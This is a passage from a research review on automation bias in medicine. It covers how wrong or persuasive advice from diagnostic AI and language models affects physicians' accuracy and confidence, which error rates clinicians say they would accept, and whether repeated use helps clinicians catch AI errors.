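Wrong advice from language models made physicians considerably less accurate in two recent studies, but did not seem to reduce accuracy in another. Language models can give reasons and sources for their advice, whereas the advice in most of the imaging experiments was a category, a mark or a percentage. Those reasons and sources might help a clinician spot a mistake or make the mistake more convincing.

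### What it takes to check a written argument

A clinician can quickly check the facts in a written diagnosis against the patient's record, but needs medical knowledge to judge whether its medical claims are true. The clinician must also consider whether another diagnosis, which the text may not mention, would fit better. Sánchez suggests that this last step comes close to diagnosing the patient unaided.

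*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes an error that researchers planted in a trial in Pakistan. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse through the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI's advice was that she had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, based on a muscle test that did not appear in the case. A careful reader could catch the invented test by rereading the case. If the advice had not cited that test, the reader would have needed to know that the antibodies pointed to a different disease to catch the error.

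An argument can also mislead when little in it is plainly false. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, used image-recognition models to diagnose skin conditions and asked GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to explain each diagnosis, including the wrong ones. GPT-4V rarely invented clinical signs, but more often cited signs that were ambiguous or only partly present. For a harmless but unusual mole that the image model had diagnosed as melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half did not match the other. Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, but it does not confirm the diagnosis.

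Clinicians can also ignore a good argument because it is hard to check. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

### How much accuracy do physicians lose?

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians who work in dermatology. Three were residents, and 20 had at least ten years' experience after residency. The researchers built a system called CORA that retrieves passages from clinical guidelines and a textbook, then has a language model, Llama-4 Scout, answer questions from those passages.

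Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, mostly from collections of medical exam questions. After each answer, they saw CORA's choice and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported that choice and could then change their own answer.

Over the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse. The physicians adopted CORA's correct advice in 64.3% of the cases where it would have helped (RAIR) and kept 64.6% of their correct answers that CORA contradicted (RSR).

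The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. Readers can also use them to calculate accuracy before and after wrong advice, and to compare these physicians with the German dermatologists who rated images of skin lesions for Küper and colleagues.

| | Physicians using CORA | Dermatologists rating images |
|---|---|---|
| Right before wrong advice (B−) | 52.2% | 51.0% |
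| Right after wrong advice (CP−) | 33.7% | 43.9% |
| Change, in percentage points | −18.5 | −7.1 |
| Right answers kept despite wrong advice (RSR) | 64.6% | 85.1% |
| Right advice adopted after a wrong first answer (RAIR) | 64.3% | 10.0% |

Both groups were right about half the time before the wrong advice, but CORA's users then lost more than twice as much accuracy. They were also far more willing to accept right advice. The type of question may explain part of the difference. A dermatologist who doubts a rating can look at the lesion again, but a physician who has forgotten which drug to try first gains little from rereading the question. The groups also had different expectations, because Küper and colleagues told their participants that the AI was 80% accurate, while the invitations to the CORA study did not disclose that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

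CORA still did much more good than harm. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, and CORA had also given the right answer for six of those 23. Chanda and colleagues caution that some of the improvement could come from having a second look. That effect was probably small, because the physicians corrected none of their 44 wrong answers to questions that CORA also got wrong.

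*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports the trial in Pakistan that included the false diagnosis of ALS. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

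| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of each error because they include the three unaltered cases. If the two groups did equally well on those three, and they were no easier than the altered cases, physicians who received wrong advice got about 62% of first-choice diagnoses right on the altered cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. Consulting the advice was voluntary, so some physicians may never have read it, and the effect on those who did could be larger.

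All the physicians in the trial had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the course helped. It shows only that trained physicians still made more errors when the advice was flawed. The trial also had no group working without AI, so the difference between its groups includes any benefit from correct advice as well as any harm from flawed advice, as it did in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

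### Physicians whose accuracy held steady

Xu and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion. They showed 153 primary care physicians, with an average of six years' experience, photographs of skin conditions and asked them for up to three diagnoses of each. The AI was right on about 79% of the photographs. Its correct predictions helped the physicians a great deal, but its wrong ones had almost no effect on their accuracy.

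The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 under a new title, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, calls expertise a "firewall". Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians caught the AI's errors.

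The physicians' results don't support such strong claims, because wrong advice could barely lower their accuracy. Without AI, their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. Each saw two or three wrong predictions, so at that rate the average physician would have been right on about 0.3 of those cases. A physician who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would show no loss of accuracy, despite having followed the AI.

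Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who were right on some cases where the AI was right but on none where it was wrong. This measure has the same weakness, because someone with 11.5% accuracy who ignored the AI completely would still have about a three-in-four chance of missing every case with wrong advice.

The researchers recruited 320 medical students to compare levels of training on the same task. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among the students. This is consistent with the imaging studies, in which beginners usually followed wrong advice more often. But students who knew less dermatology would also miss more of those cases without deferring, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the AI.

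One of the study's results also fits poorly with the idea of a firewall. The share of physicians who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis and GPT-4V's explanation before giving their own diagnosis than when they answered first. Their final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders.

### Are fluent explanations more persuasive?

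Physicians don't seem to discount advice because it comes from an AI, though doing so would reduce the harm from wrong advice. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study, published in October, in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's. They adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed the advice came from an AI or a specialist. Gaube and colleagues had found much the same with chest X-rays. The faculty's similar adoption rates suggest that labelling advice as AI-generated is unlikely to make doctors much more careful with it, but they don't show whether the faculty could recognise bad recommendations.

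The content of the advice may matter more than its label. Xu and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment by randomly assigning each of 623 laypeople a format for the AI's advice. The participants judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole.

People who saw only the prediction and the model's confidence gained 8.6 percentage points in accuracy when the AI was right and lost 14.6 when it was wrong. With an explanation by GPT-4V, the gain was 13.4 points and the loss 21.1. The effects of heat maps and similar images fell between these. Most of the loss therefore occurred with the wrong prediction alone, and the written explanation added 6.5 points. Both university accounts stress how easily explanations misled laypeople, but the loss of about 21% in Columbia's account includes the loss that occurred without an explanation.

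The explanations also did more good than harm, because the AI was right on 10 of every 12 photographs. Average accuracy rose by 7.7 points with GPT-4V's text and by 4.8 points with the prediction alone. On these figures, laypeople would do better without the text only if the AI were wrong on more than about 42% of photographs. That calculation counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, but a patient would not consider them equal.

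Explanations may have a different effect on people who can test them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists written cases with images and advice from GPT-4. Some saw only a diagnosis, some saw the five most likely diagnoses in order, and others saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, the step-by-step version led to the highest accuracy and helped radiologists rely on the advice more appropriately, while the list of five increased the risk that they would follow wrong suggestions.

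One possible reason is that step-by-step reasoning contains specific statements that a radiologist can compare with the image, while a list of diagnoses looks thorough but gives the reader little to check. Xu makes a similar point in Columbia's account: experts can test an explanation against what they already know, but less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence.

Zewe's article reports that the primary care physicians did best when the prediction came with no explanation, which seems to conflict with the radiologists' results. The evidence for a conflict is weak, because the physicians' gain was 8.1 points smaller with GPT-4V's text than with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.268).

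### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Developers often add citations so that users can check a language model's answer. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, how much the physicians relied on CORA depended heavily on whether they thought its citations supported the answer.

| Physician's judgement of the citations | Right advice adopted (RAIR) | Right answer kept despite wrong advice (RSR) |
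|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians almost always kept their own right answer when no citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one, but they gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a citation did seem to support it. CORA answered each question only with one of the listed options, so fluent prose can't explain this difference. The persuasive text came from guidelines and a textbook.

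Many of these physicians accepted wrong answers even though the study required them to judge every cited passage, with the relevant sentences highlighted, before they could revise their own answer. Citations are supposed to guard against such mistakes, but a doctor in a busy clinic would probably check them less carefully than these physicians did.

Chanda and colleagues think the physicians had trouble distinguishing a passage on the right topic from one that establishes the answer. For example, a passage might say that a drug works for a disease when the question was which drug to try first. Checking that a citation is real and relevant would not catch this error.

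The evidence that citations cause the problem is limited. The RSR figures come from only 48 decisions, and the 95% intervals are wide, at 17% to 53% with a supportive citation and 79% to 100% without one. The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, and no group saw CORA's answers without citations. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Those who had already begun to doubt their own answer may have been more likely to see support for CORA's, so the ratings may partly reflect persuasion that had already happened.

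Relying on citations was also reasonable. In 144 cases, the physician judged a citation supportive and either the physician or CORA was right, but not both. CORA was right in 121 of these cases, so physicians would have done better by always deferring to it than they actually did, since they ended up right in only 101. A citation that seemed supportive was therefore a useful sign that CORA was right, and telling physicians to ignore such citations would probably have made them less accurate. But relying on citations makes errors that come with a plausible one much harder to catch.

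### Confidence after a misleading explanation

Accuracy figures don't show whether people who follow wrong advice still have doubts. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 111 medical students who had not yet begun clinical training. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions about written cases, in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive correct AI explanations, plausible but misleading ones, or none.

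Misleading explanations significantly lowered accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) add in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* that the students' confidence rose with AI assistance, and that those given misleading explanations tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong.

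That false confidence could do more harm than the wrong answer alone, because doubt often leads a student to ask a senior doctor for help. If a misleading explanation removes that doubt, the student may never ask, and the senior doctor loses a chance to catch the mistake.

Teng and colleagues conclude that the harm from false explanations was "more potent and robust" than the benefit of correct ones (quoted in Solan, 2026, *Study*). The harm is clear, but the lack of benefit is less certain, because if the three groups were roughly equal in size, each had only about 37 students, which may be too few to detect a modest improvement. Correct advice helped people considerably in the studies by Chanda and by Xu.

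Xu and colleagues found a similar problem with confidence among laypeople. When the AI was wrong, GPT-4V's explanations weakened the link between laypeople's confidence and their accuracy. Among the primary care physicians, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was higher with GPT-4V's explanations (0.49) than without AI (0.08), though the low figure without AI may partly reflect how rarely those physicians were right.

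### Why the results differ

| Participants | Advice | Task | Result with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 physicians in dermatology (Chanda and colleagues) | Llama-4 Scout's answers with cited passages | Multiple-choice questions | Accuracy fell by 18.5 points |
| 44 physicians trained in AI literacy (Qazi and colleagues) | ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, some with planted errors | Open-ended diagnosis of written cases | First-choice accuracy was 18.3 points lower, averaged over altered and unaltered cases |
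| 111 medical students (Teng and colleagues) | Correct or misleading AI explanations | Multiple-choice questions about written cases | Accuracy was significantly lower than with no explanation |
| 153 primary care physicians (Xu and colleagues) | Image models' diagnoses, some explained by GPT-4V | Open-ended diagnosis of photographs | Accuracy barely changed, from a very low starting point |
| 623 laypeople (Xu and colleagues) | Image models' diagnoses, some explained by GPT-4V | Melanoma or harmless mole | Accuracy fell by 21.1 points with GPT-4V's explanations |

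The primary care physicians are the exception among these groups, probably mainly because their unaided accuracy was low. Accuracy could fall much further among the physicians in Pakistan, since those with unaltered advice got 90.5% of their first-choice diagnoses right. The researchers there could also plant errors in cases that physicians could solve, whereas CORA's own errors fell on harder questions. The primary care physicians got only 52% of those harder questions right, compared with 71% overall.

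Expertise probably protects clinicians from wrong advice, but only on what they know well. The dermatology physicians lost almost as much accuracy as the laypeople, although the questions were in their own field. Some of their correct first answers may have been lucky guesses, which are common on multiple-choice tests and easy to give up. Chanda and colleagues did not ask the physicians how sure they were of their first answers, so we can't tell whether they gave up guesses or answers they knew. An open-ended diagnosis is much harder to guess, so the drop in accuracy in Pakistan is better evidence that wrong advice can override what a physician knows.

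All the models named here are older than the best ones now available. In the tests by Chanda and colleagues, GPT-5 answered 93% of a larger set of dermatology questions correctly, while CORA with Llama-4 Scout was right in about 87% of the decisions the physicians faced. A better model gives clinicians fewer wrong answers to catch, but none of these experiments tested whether the remaining errors are harder to recognise.

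## What error rate will clinicians accept from a diagnostic AI?

Every diagnostic AI makes some mistakes, so anyone who buys or uses one has to decide how many are too many. The Brescia radiologists' 2-point limit doesn't answer this question because it applies to a single X-ray. In surveys, clinicians mostly say that an AI should err less often than a person doing the same job, but they are more forgiving when they use real or simulated tools.

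### What people say they will accept

*Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues, 2026) reports on a questionnaire posted to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden. It described three tasks: triaging patients with chest pain, triaging patients with a sore throat, and detecting heart attacks on an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity). For each task, the researchers stated how well people perform now and asked how many cases an AI should be allowed to miss or refer unnecessarily.

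In the chest pain example, a nurse correctly refers 84 of 100 true emergencies. The physicians required an AI to refer 95, and the public required all 100. Of 100 patients who don't need referral, the nurse refers 66, and both groups would let an AI refer up to 50. Answers on the other two tasks followed a similar pattern. The two groups' figures are presumably medians, because the public's mean could be 100 only if every member of the public surveyed had answered 100.

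The response rates were 45% among physicians and 31% among the public, so people with strong views on AI may be overrepresented. Respondents also gave up nothing by demanding high accuracy in a questionnaire, and they might have accepted lower accuracy if the alternative had been a long wait for a nurse. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* notes in its introduction that even a modestly accurate AI can be useful if it eases workload or widens access to care.

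Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, describe a much less formal poll. Their hospital in Copenhagen had just started using an AI to diagnose osteoarthritis of the knee, and a local expert judged that it had misdiagnosed the first patient. The team then asked staff at a morning meeting what error rate they would accept on these X-rays from radiologists and radiographers, and what rate they would accept from an AI. The answers averaged 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI.

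That comparison includes only 44 people, some of them secretaries and administrators. The team did not record anyone's role, so we can't tell from the poll what clinicians thought. Everyone answered the question about people first. The team dropped one respondent as an outlier, who would have accepted errors in 30% of cases from people and 80% from an AI. Including that person would raise the averages to about 11.7% for people and 8.4% for AI, narrowing the gap from 4.5 points to 3.3.

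The AI had erred on 13% of cases in validation, about twice the rate the staff said they would accept from AI but close to the rate they would accept from people. Human readers had erred at a similar rate, 10% to 14%. Some of these errors may be differences of opinion, since experts often disagree about knee osteoarthritis.

Two surveys in Australia and New Zealand asked specialists how well an AI should perform compared with their colleagues, rather than asking them to name an acceptable error rate. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* (Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) received replies from 632 eye specialists, radiologists, radiation oncologists and dermatologists, including trainees. Of these, 64.1% wanted an AI to outperform the average specialist when used for disease screening, and 80.1% wanted this for diagnostic decision support. *Attitudes Towards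 the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Partridge, Janda and colleagues, 2025) put a similar question to 122 Australian dermatologists and trainees.

| Error level the AI must reach | Melanoma screening by non-specialists | Decision support for dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the best dermatologist | 14.8% | 22.1% |
| Equal to the best | 23.0% | 30.3% |
| Better than the average | 23.8% | 18.0% |
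| Equal to the average | 24.6% | 18.9% |
| Equal to the worst | 7.4% | 4.1% |
| No answer | 6.6% | 6.6% |

Just over half wanted a decision aid to be at least as good as the best dermatologist. It seems odd that specialists in both surveys set a higher bar for a tool that a specialist would check than for one used in screening. They may have been judging the tool by how much it would help its user. A non-specialist can gain a lot from an AI that is as good as an average dermatologist, while a dermatologist may expect to gain little from the same AI. But an AI no better than its user can still help if its mistakes differ from the user's.

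Both surveys had low response rates (5% to 20% across the colleges in the first, 16% in the second). Most respondents had never used AI clinically (81% in the first, 57% in the second), so they had little experience to draw on.

### Why one rate cannot serve every task

The Swedish physicians seem to roughly agree with the Copenhagen staff, since they would let an AI miss 5% of emergencies. But their answers allow a very large number of false alarms. Suppose that of 1,000 people with chest pain, 100 have a true emergency.

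| | Nurse | AI that just meets the physicians' standard | AI that refers nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed, of 100 | 16 | 5 | 100 |
| Unnecessary referrals, of 900 | 594 | 450 | 0 |
| Overall error rate | 61% | 45.5% | 10% |

The physicians would accept an AI that was wrong about 45.5% of these patients. The AI that refers nobody has by far the lowest error rate, but it would be lethal because it would miss every emergency. A tolerated error rate therefore means very little for this task unless it separates missed emergencies from false alarms. In the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, Arvidsson gives the opposite example of an AI that never misses a serious disease because it declares everyone sick, which makes it useless.

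The problem is worse when the condition is rare. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, discusses software for detecting blood samples taken from the wrong patient. These mix-ups are so rare that missing them hardly changes the software's overall accuracy, but a small drop in specificity can produce many false alerts for staff to investigate.

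The error rate clinicians will accept also depends on how serious the errors are. A missed heart attack can kill, whereas a misread knee X-ray usually delays the right treatment. Outside medicine, participants in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) rated an AI lower when it missed someone who was in danger or easy to see.

The acceptable error rate also depends on what would happen without the AI. A system that catches 95% of emergencies improves on a nurse who catches 84%, but it would miss more than a team that already catches 99%. Lenskjold and colleagues ask whether a hospital short of radiologists should accept an AI that is slightly worse than people because it frees radiologists for harder work. Accepting one could be reasonable for knee osteoarthritis but would be much harder to defend for chest pain.

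### Does stated tolerance predict behaviour?

If clinicians acted on the standards they state, they would be wary of an AI that was often wrong. The readers in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* were not especially wary. The AI disagreed with the reference standard in 12% of cases, nearly twice the rate that the Copenhagen staff would tolerate. Readers followed it in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and in roughly three quarters of its false alarms. (The published shares for false alarms add up to more than 100%, so that figure is approximate.)

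Their reliance on the AI was sensible overall. Their score on a standard measure of how well they separated normal from abnormal images rose from 68.9% without the AI to 90.0% with it. On this measure, 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Nobody asked these readers what error rate they would accept, so the comparison is between different groups of people doing different tasks. It still suggests that a clinician can say they would accept an error rate of "no more than 7%" and yet work happily with a tool that is wrong more often.

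Clinicians can only count the errors they notice, so one who goes along with an AI in 70% of the cases where it misses something will probably think it misses much less than it does. In *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a synthesis of interview studies, some people said that AI should work "flawlessly", and many judged its credibility by how well it agreed with clinicians. An AI judged this way gains credibility when it makes the same mistake as the clinician and loses it when it correctly finds something the clinician missed.

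Clinicians have also started using some tools whose accuracy no one has established. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* cites surveys in which the share of UK general practitioners using generative AI not approved for medical use rose from 20% in 2024 to 25% in 2025. The Swedish physicians were more cautious. Just over 70% had tried chat-based tools, but few used them for clinical decisions.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, clinicians treated an AI's errors more strictly than a colleague's. A second reader reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had given that opinion. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly found. Gaube and colleagues found no such difference when they gave clinicians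 the same advice and changed only whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person, so the AI's mistakes in the screening study may have been easier to spot.

### When is an aid worse than none?

Stated tolerance can be compared with the accuracy below which an aid does more harm than good. Wickens and Dixon (2007) put this threshold at about 70%, a widely cited estimate. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how Wickens and Dixon arrived at that figure and then repeats the analysis with different methods.

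Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, of people's performance with and without an imperfect automated aid. They scored each comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 if the difference was not significant, with a few scores of 2 or −2. They fitted a straight line relating these scores to the aid's reliability, the share of events it judged correctly. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

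Rein and colleagues used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measured the size of each effect, not just whether it was significant. Their line crossed zero effect at 65%, with an interval from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm, both from the same research group, and without them there would be no crossing point to estimate.

Reliability also explained only about a quarter of the variation in effects. In two flight simulation studies, aids that were 60% to 64% reliable mostly worsened people's performance, but in a visual search task, an aid that was 67% reliable greatly improved it. None of the tasks was medical, and most participants were students. The figure is least useful for screening. If fewer than one person in 100 has the disease, an aid that never flags anything is more than 99% reliable.

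The medical experiments described earlier allow a similar calculation. Suppose right advice raises accuracy by some amount and wrong advice lowers it by another. An aid then breaks even when

share of right advice = loss ÷ (gain + loss)

This formula produced the earlier estimate of about 60% for the prescribing alerts tested by Lyell and colleagues. It gives about 61% for the laypeople who judged moles with GPT-4V's explanations and about 53% for the physicians who used CORA. These estimates are below 70% but well inside the interval that Rein and colleagues found. They again depend on the assumption that people would respond to advice the same way whatever the AI's error rate.

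An AI could therefore be wrong on a third of cases and still improve average accuracy, although the people in these surveys would reject it. Their standards can still be reasonable, because at the break-even point a hospital pays for a tool that brings no benefit, and an unchanged average can conceal a shift towards more dangerous mistakes. But *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Automation* cites evidence that people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable, even when they would do better to ignore it.

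### How accurate must an AI be for novice nurses?

Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, sets a limit on clinicians' errors and calculates how accurate an AI must be to stay within it. The simulation uses a simple formula:

error rate = reliance × (1 − AI accuracy)

In the model, reliance is the probability that the nurse follows the AI. It rises with the AI's accuracy and the complexity of the task, and falls with the nurse's experience. If the AI is right 70% of the time and a novice follows it 88% of the time, the novice's error rate is 0.88 × 0.30, or about 26%. The AI must be right about 89% of the time to keep a novice's error rate on complex tasks below 10%. If the task is simple and the nurse has ten years' experience, 81% is enough.

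The 89% figure is mostly arithmetic rather than an empirical finding. Someone who always follows the AI makes exactly as many errors as it does, so the AI would need to be 90% accurate to keep that person's error rate to 10%. Tajima's novices follow the AI 94% of the time on complex tasks, which lowers the required accuracy by less than a percentage point.

The data come from three experiments in which 3,502 online workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. Tajima used the data to estimate how reliance changes with accuracy, but chose the effects of experience and complexity on theoretical grounds. Tajima built into the simulation the assumption that novices need a more accurate AI than experts do, so the results can't be evidence for it. Tajima calls the thresholds illustrative and says they need testing with nurses.

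The experiments also measured reliance mainly with the agreement fraction, which overstates the AI's influence. In one experiment, participants agreed with the AI in 64.2% of cases when it was right half the time and in 66.4% when it was right 80% of the time, so they barely distinguished between the two models.

The formula further assumes that nurses are always right when they overrule the AI. Tajima tests a second version that drops this assumption:

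error rate = reliance × (1 − AI accuracy) + (1 − reliance) × (1 − nurse's accuracy)

Novices' own accuracy hardly changes the result on complex tasks, because they rarely overrule the AI. If they are right only 60% of the time on their own, the accuracy required of the AI rises from 89% to 92%. In the model, experienced nurses on simple tasks overrule even a perfect AI about 43% of the time, so if they are right no more than 70% of the time on their own, no AI can bring their errors below 10%.

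Resilience to wrong advice can make up for some of the AI's inaccuracy. If novices on complex tasks followed wrong advice half as often as the model assumes, the AI accuracy needed to keep their error rate below 20% would fall from 78% to 52%.

Tajima concludes that general-purpose language models fall well short of the requirement, with 50% to 70% accuracy on complex clinical tasks. That range comes from benchmarks published in 2024 and is out of date. GPT-5 scored far higher on the dermatology questions used by Chanda and colleagues, though those were multiple-choice questions, which are easier than many clinical decisions.

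### Are rare errors harder to catch?

Demanding a very accurate AI might have a drawback, because users who rarely see it err may stop looking for errors and miss the few that occur. Research on rare targets gives this argument some support. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did and 30% when one in 100 did.

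*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) found a similar difference among specialists. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

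The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers. The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, and they read all the images in about three hours. But Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where real patients seemed to be at stake, and that this would have reduced the effect they found.

People who rarely find a target tend to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before reporting one. This tendency is hard to remove. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) review failed attempts, such as making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at. In their own experiments, students found more of the rare target letters when the researchers mixed in extra images that contained one. The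 benefit seemed to come from making the letters feel more common.

In all these studies, targets were rare rather than AI errors, so they don't test the argument directly. Kunar describes experiments that come closer, in which non-clinicians missed many more cancers when computer marks were wrong or absent, and wrong marks hurt performance more when targets were rare. In screening, an AI's misses are rare because few people have the disease and the AI finds most of those who do.

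In the earlier example, an AI that only just met the Swedish physicians' standard would miss one emergency in every 200 patients but refer almost half of them unnecessarily. Its users would get constant practice at rejecting false alarms but almost none at spotting misses.

Clinicians should miss fewer errors in total when an AI is more accurate, even if they miss a larger share of its errors. If they missed AI errors at the same rates as Wolfe's participants missed targets, then in 1,000 cases they would overlook 35 errors by an AI that was wrong 50% of the time, 16 by one that was wrong 10% of the time and 3 by one that was wrong 1% of the time. In Tajima's simulation, the predicted error rate also falls steadily as the AI gets more accurate.

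Frequent AI errors do not reliably keep people alert either. In the aneurysm study by Kim and colleagues, the AI's marks were wrong on half of the scans, and the residents still acted on many of the false marks. Choosing a less accurate tool would therefore do little to make a hospital's clinicians more vigilant.

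## Does repeated use make clinicians better or worse at catching AI errors?

Most of the experiments described so far tested clinicians in one or two sessions, but a hospital may use the same tool for years. Savardi and colleagues think training with AI encourages residents to respond critically to its failures, but they did not follow the Brescia residents long enough to test this. Long use could also make clinicians worse at catching the tool's errors, if they come to trust it too much or lose the skills they need to check it.

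### Do physicians learn from what happens to their patients?

Clinicians can learn from an AI tool's mistakes only if they find out about them, which may happen late or never. For instance, a cancer that both the AI and the radiologist missed may be found a year later at another hospital. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians much faster feedback and tested whether the physicians used it.

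The two online experiments involved 223 physicians, who had an average of 13 years' experience in the first and 11 in the second. The physicians imagined treating an invented disease with a drug still in development. Each saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time. An AI had labelled half as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

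The labels were meaningless because patients with either label responded to the drug in the same way. In the first experiment the drug worked moderately well, and in the second it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it.

| | Experiment 1: "high" label | Experiment 1: "low" label | Experiment 2: "high" label | Experiment 2: "low" label |
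|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered if treated | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered if untreated | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Patients whom physicians treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician withheld a useful drug from about 13 of the 30 patients with the "low" label. Withholding it prevented roughly seven recoveries in that group, compared with fewer than two among the patients with the "high" label.

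The physicians' decisions may have helped hide the AI's error. They gave the drug to more of the 30 patients labeled "high," so about 19 of them recovered, compared with about 14 of the other 30. The label therefore seemed to predict recovery, when it actually predicted who would get the drug. To discover the error, a physician had to compare the two groups' recovery rates among treated patients only.

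That can't explain the second experiment, in which 70% of patients recovered whether or not the physician treated them. The average physician left about 25 patients untreated and saw about 18 of them recover, which was good evidence that the drug did nothing. The physicians still rated it as moderately effective, and as more effective for patients with the "high" label.

Neither experiment had a group that saw no labels, so the general belief that a useless drug worked may not be evidence of the AI's influence, although the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings is. Vinas and colleagues note that people often overrate an ineffective treatment when most patients recover anyway. The averages also cover all 60 patients, so they don't show whether some physicians began to doubt the labels towards the end.

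The task was also much simpler than clinical work. The physicians had no histories or test results, only a label for each patient, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Doctors with real patients have more information they can use to challenge an AI, but they rarely get such quick and complete feedback.

### A good AI that gets worse

The AI in those experiments was useless from the start. Clinicians may find it harder to notice when a tool gets worse after working well long enough to gain their trust. Sánchez warns that diagnostic models can deteriorate this way unnoticed as patterns of disease change.

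*Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence during an artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which the AI's advice suddenly got worse. Liu later reanalysed the experiment as a test of resilience. The 100 participants were people who knew the rules of chess, not clinicians, and they solved 30 chess puzzles. For each puzzle, they chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final move and learned whether it was good. For half of the players, the AI suggested a good move 80% of the time in the first 20 puzzles and only 20% of the time in the last ten.

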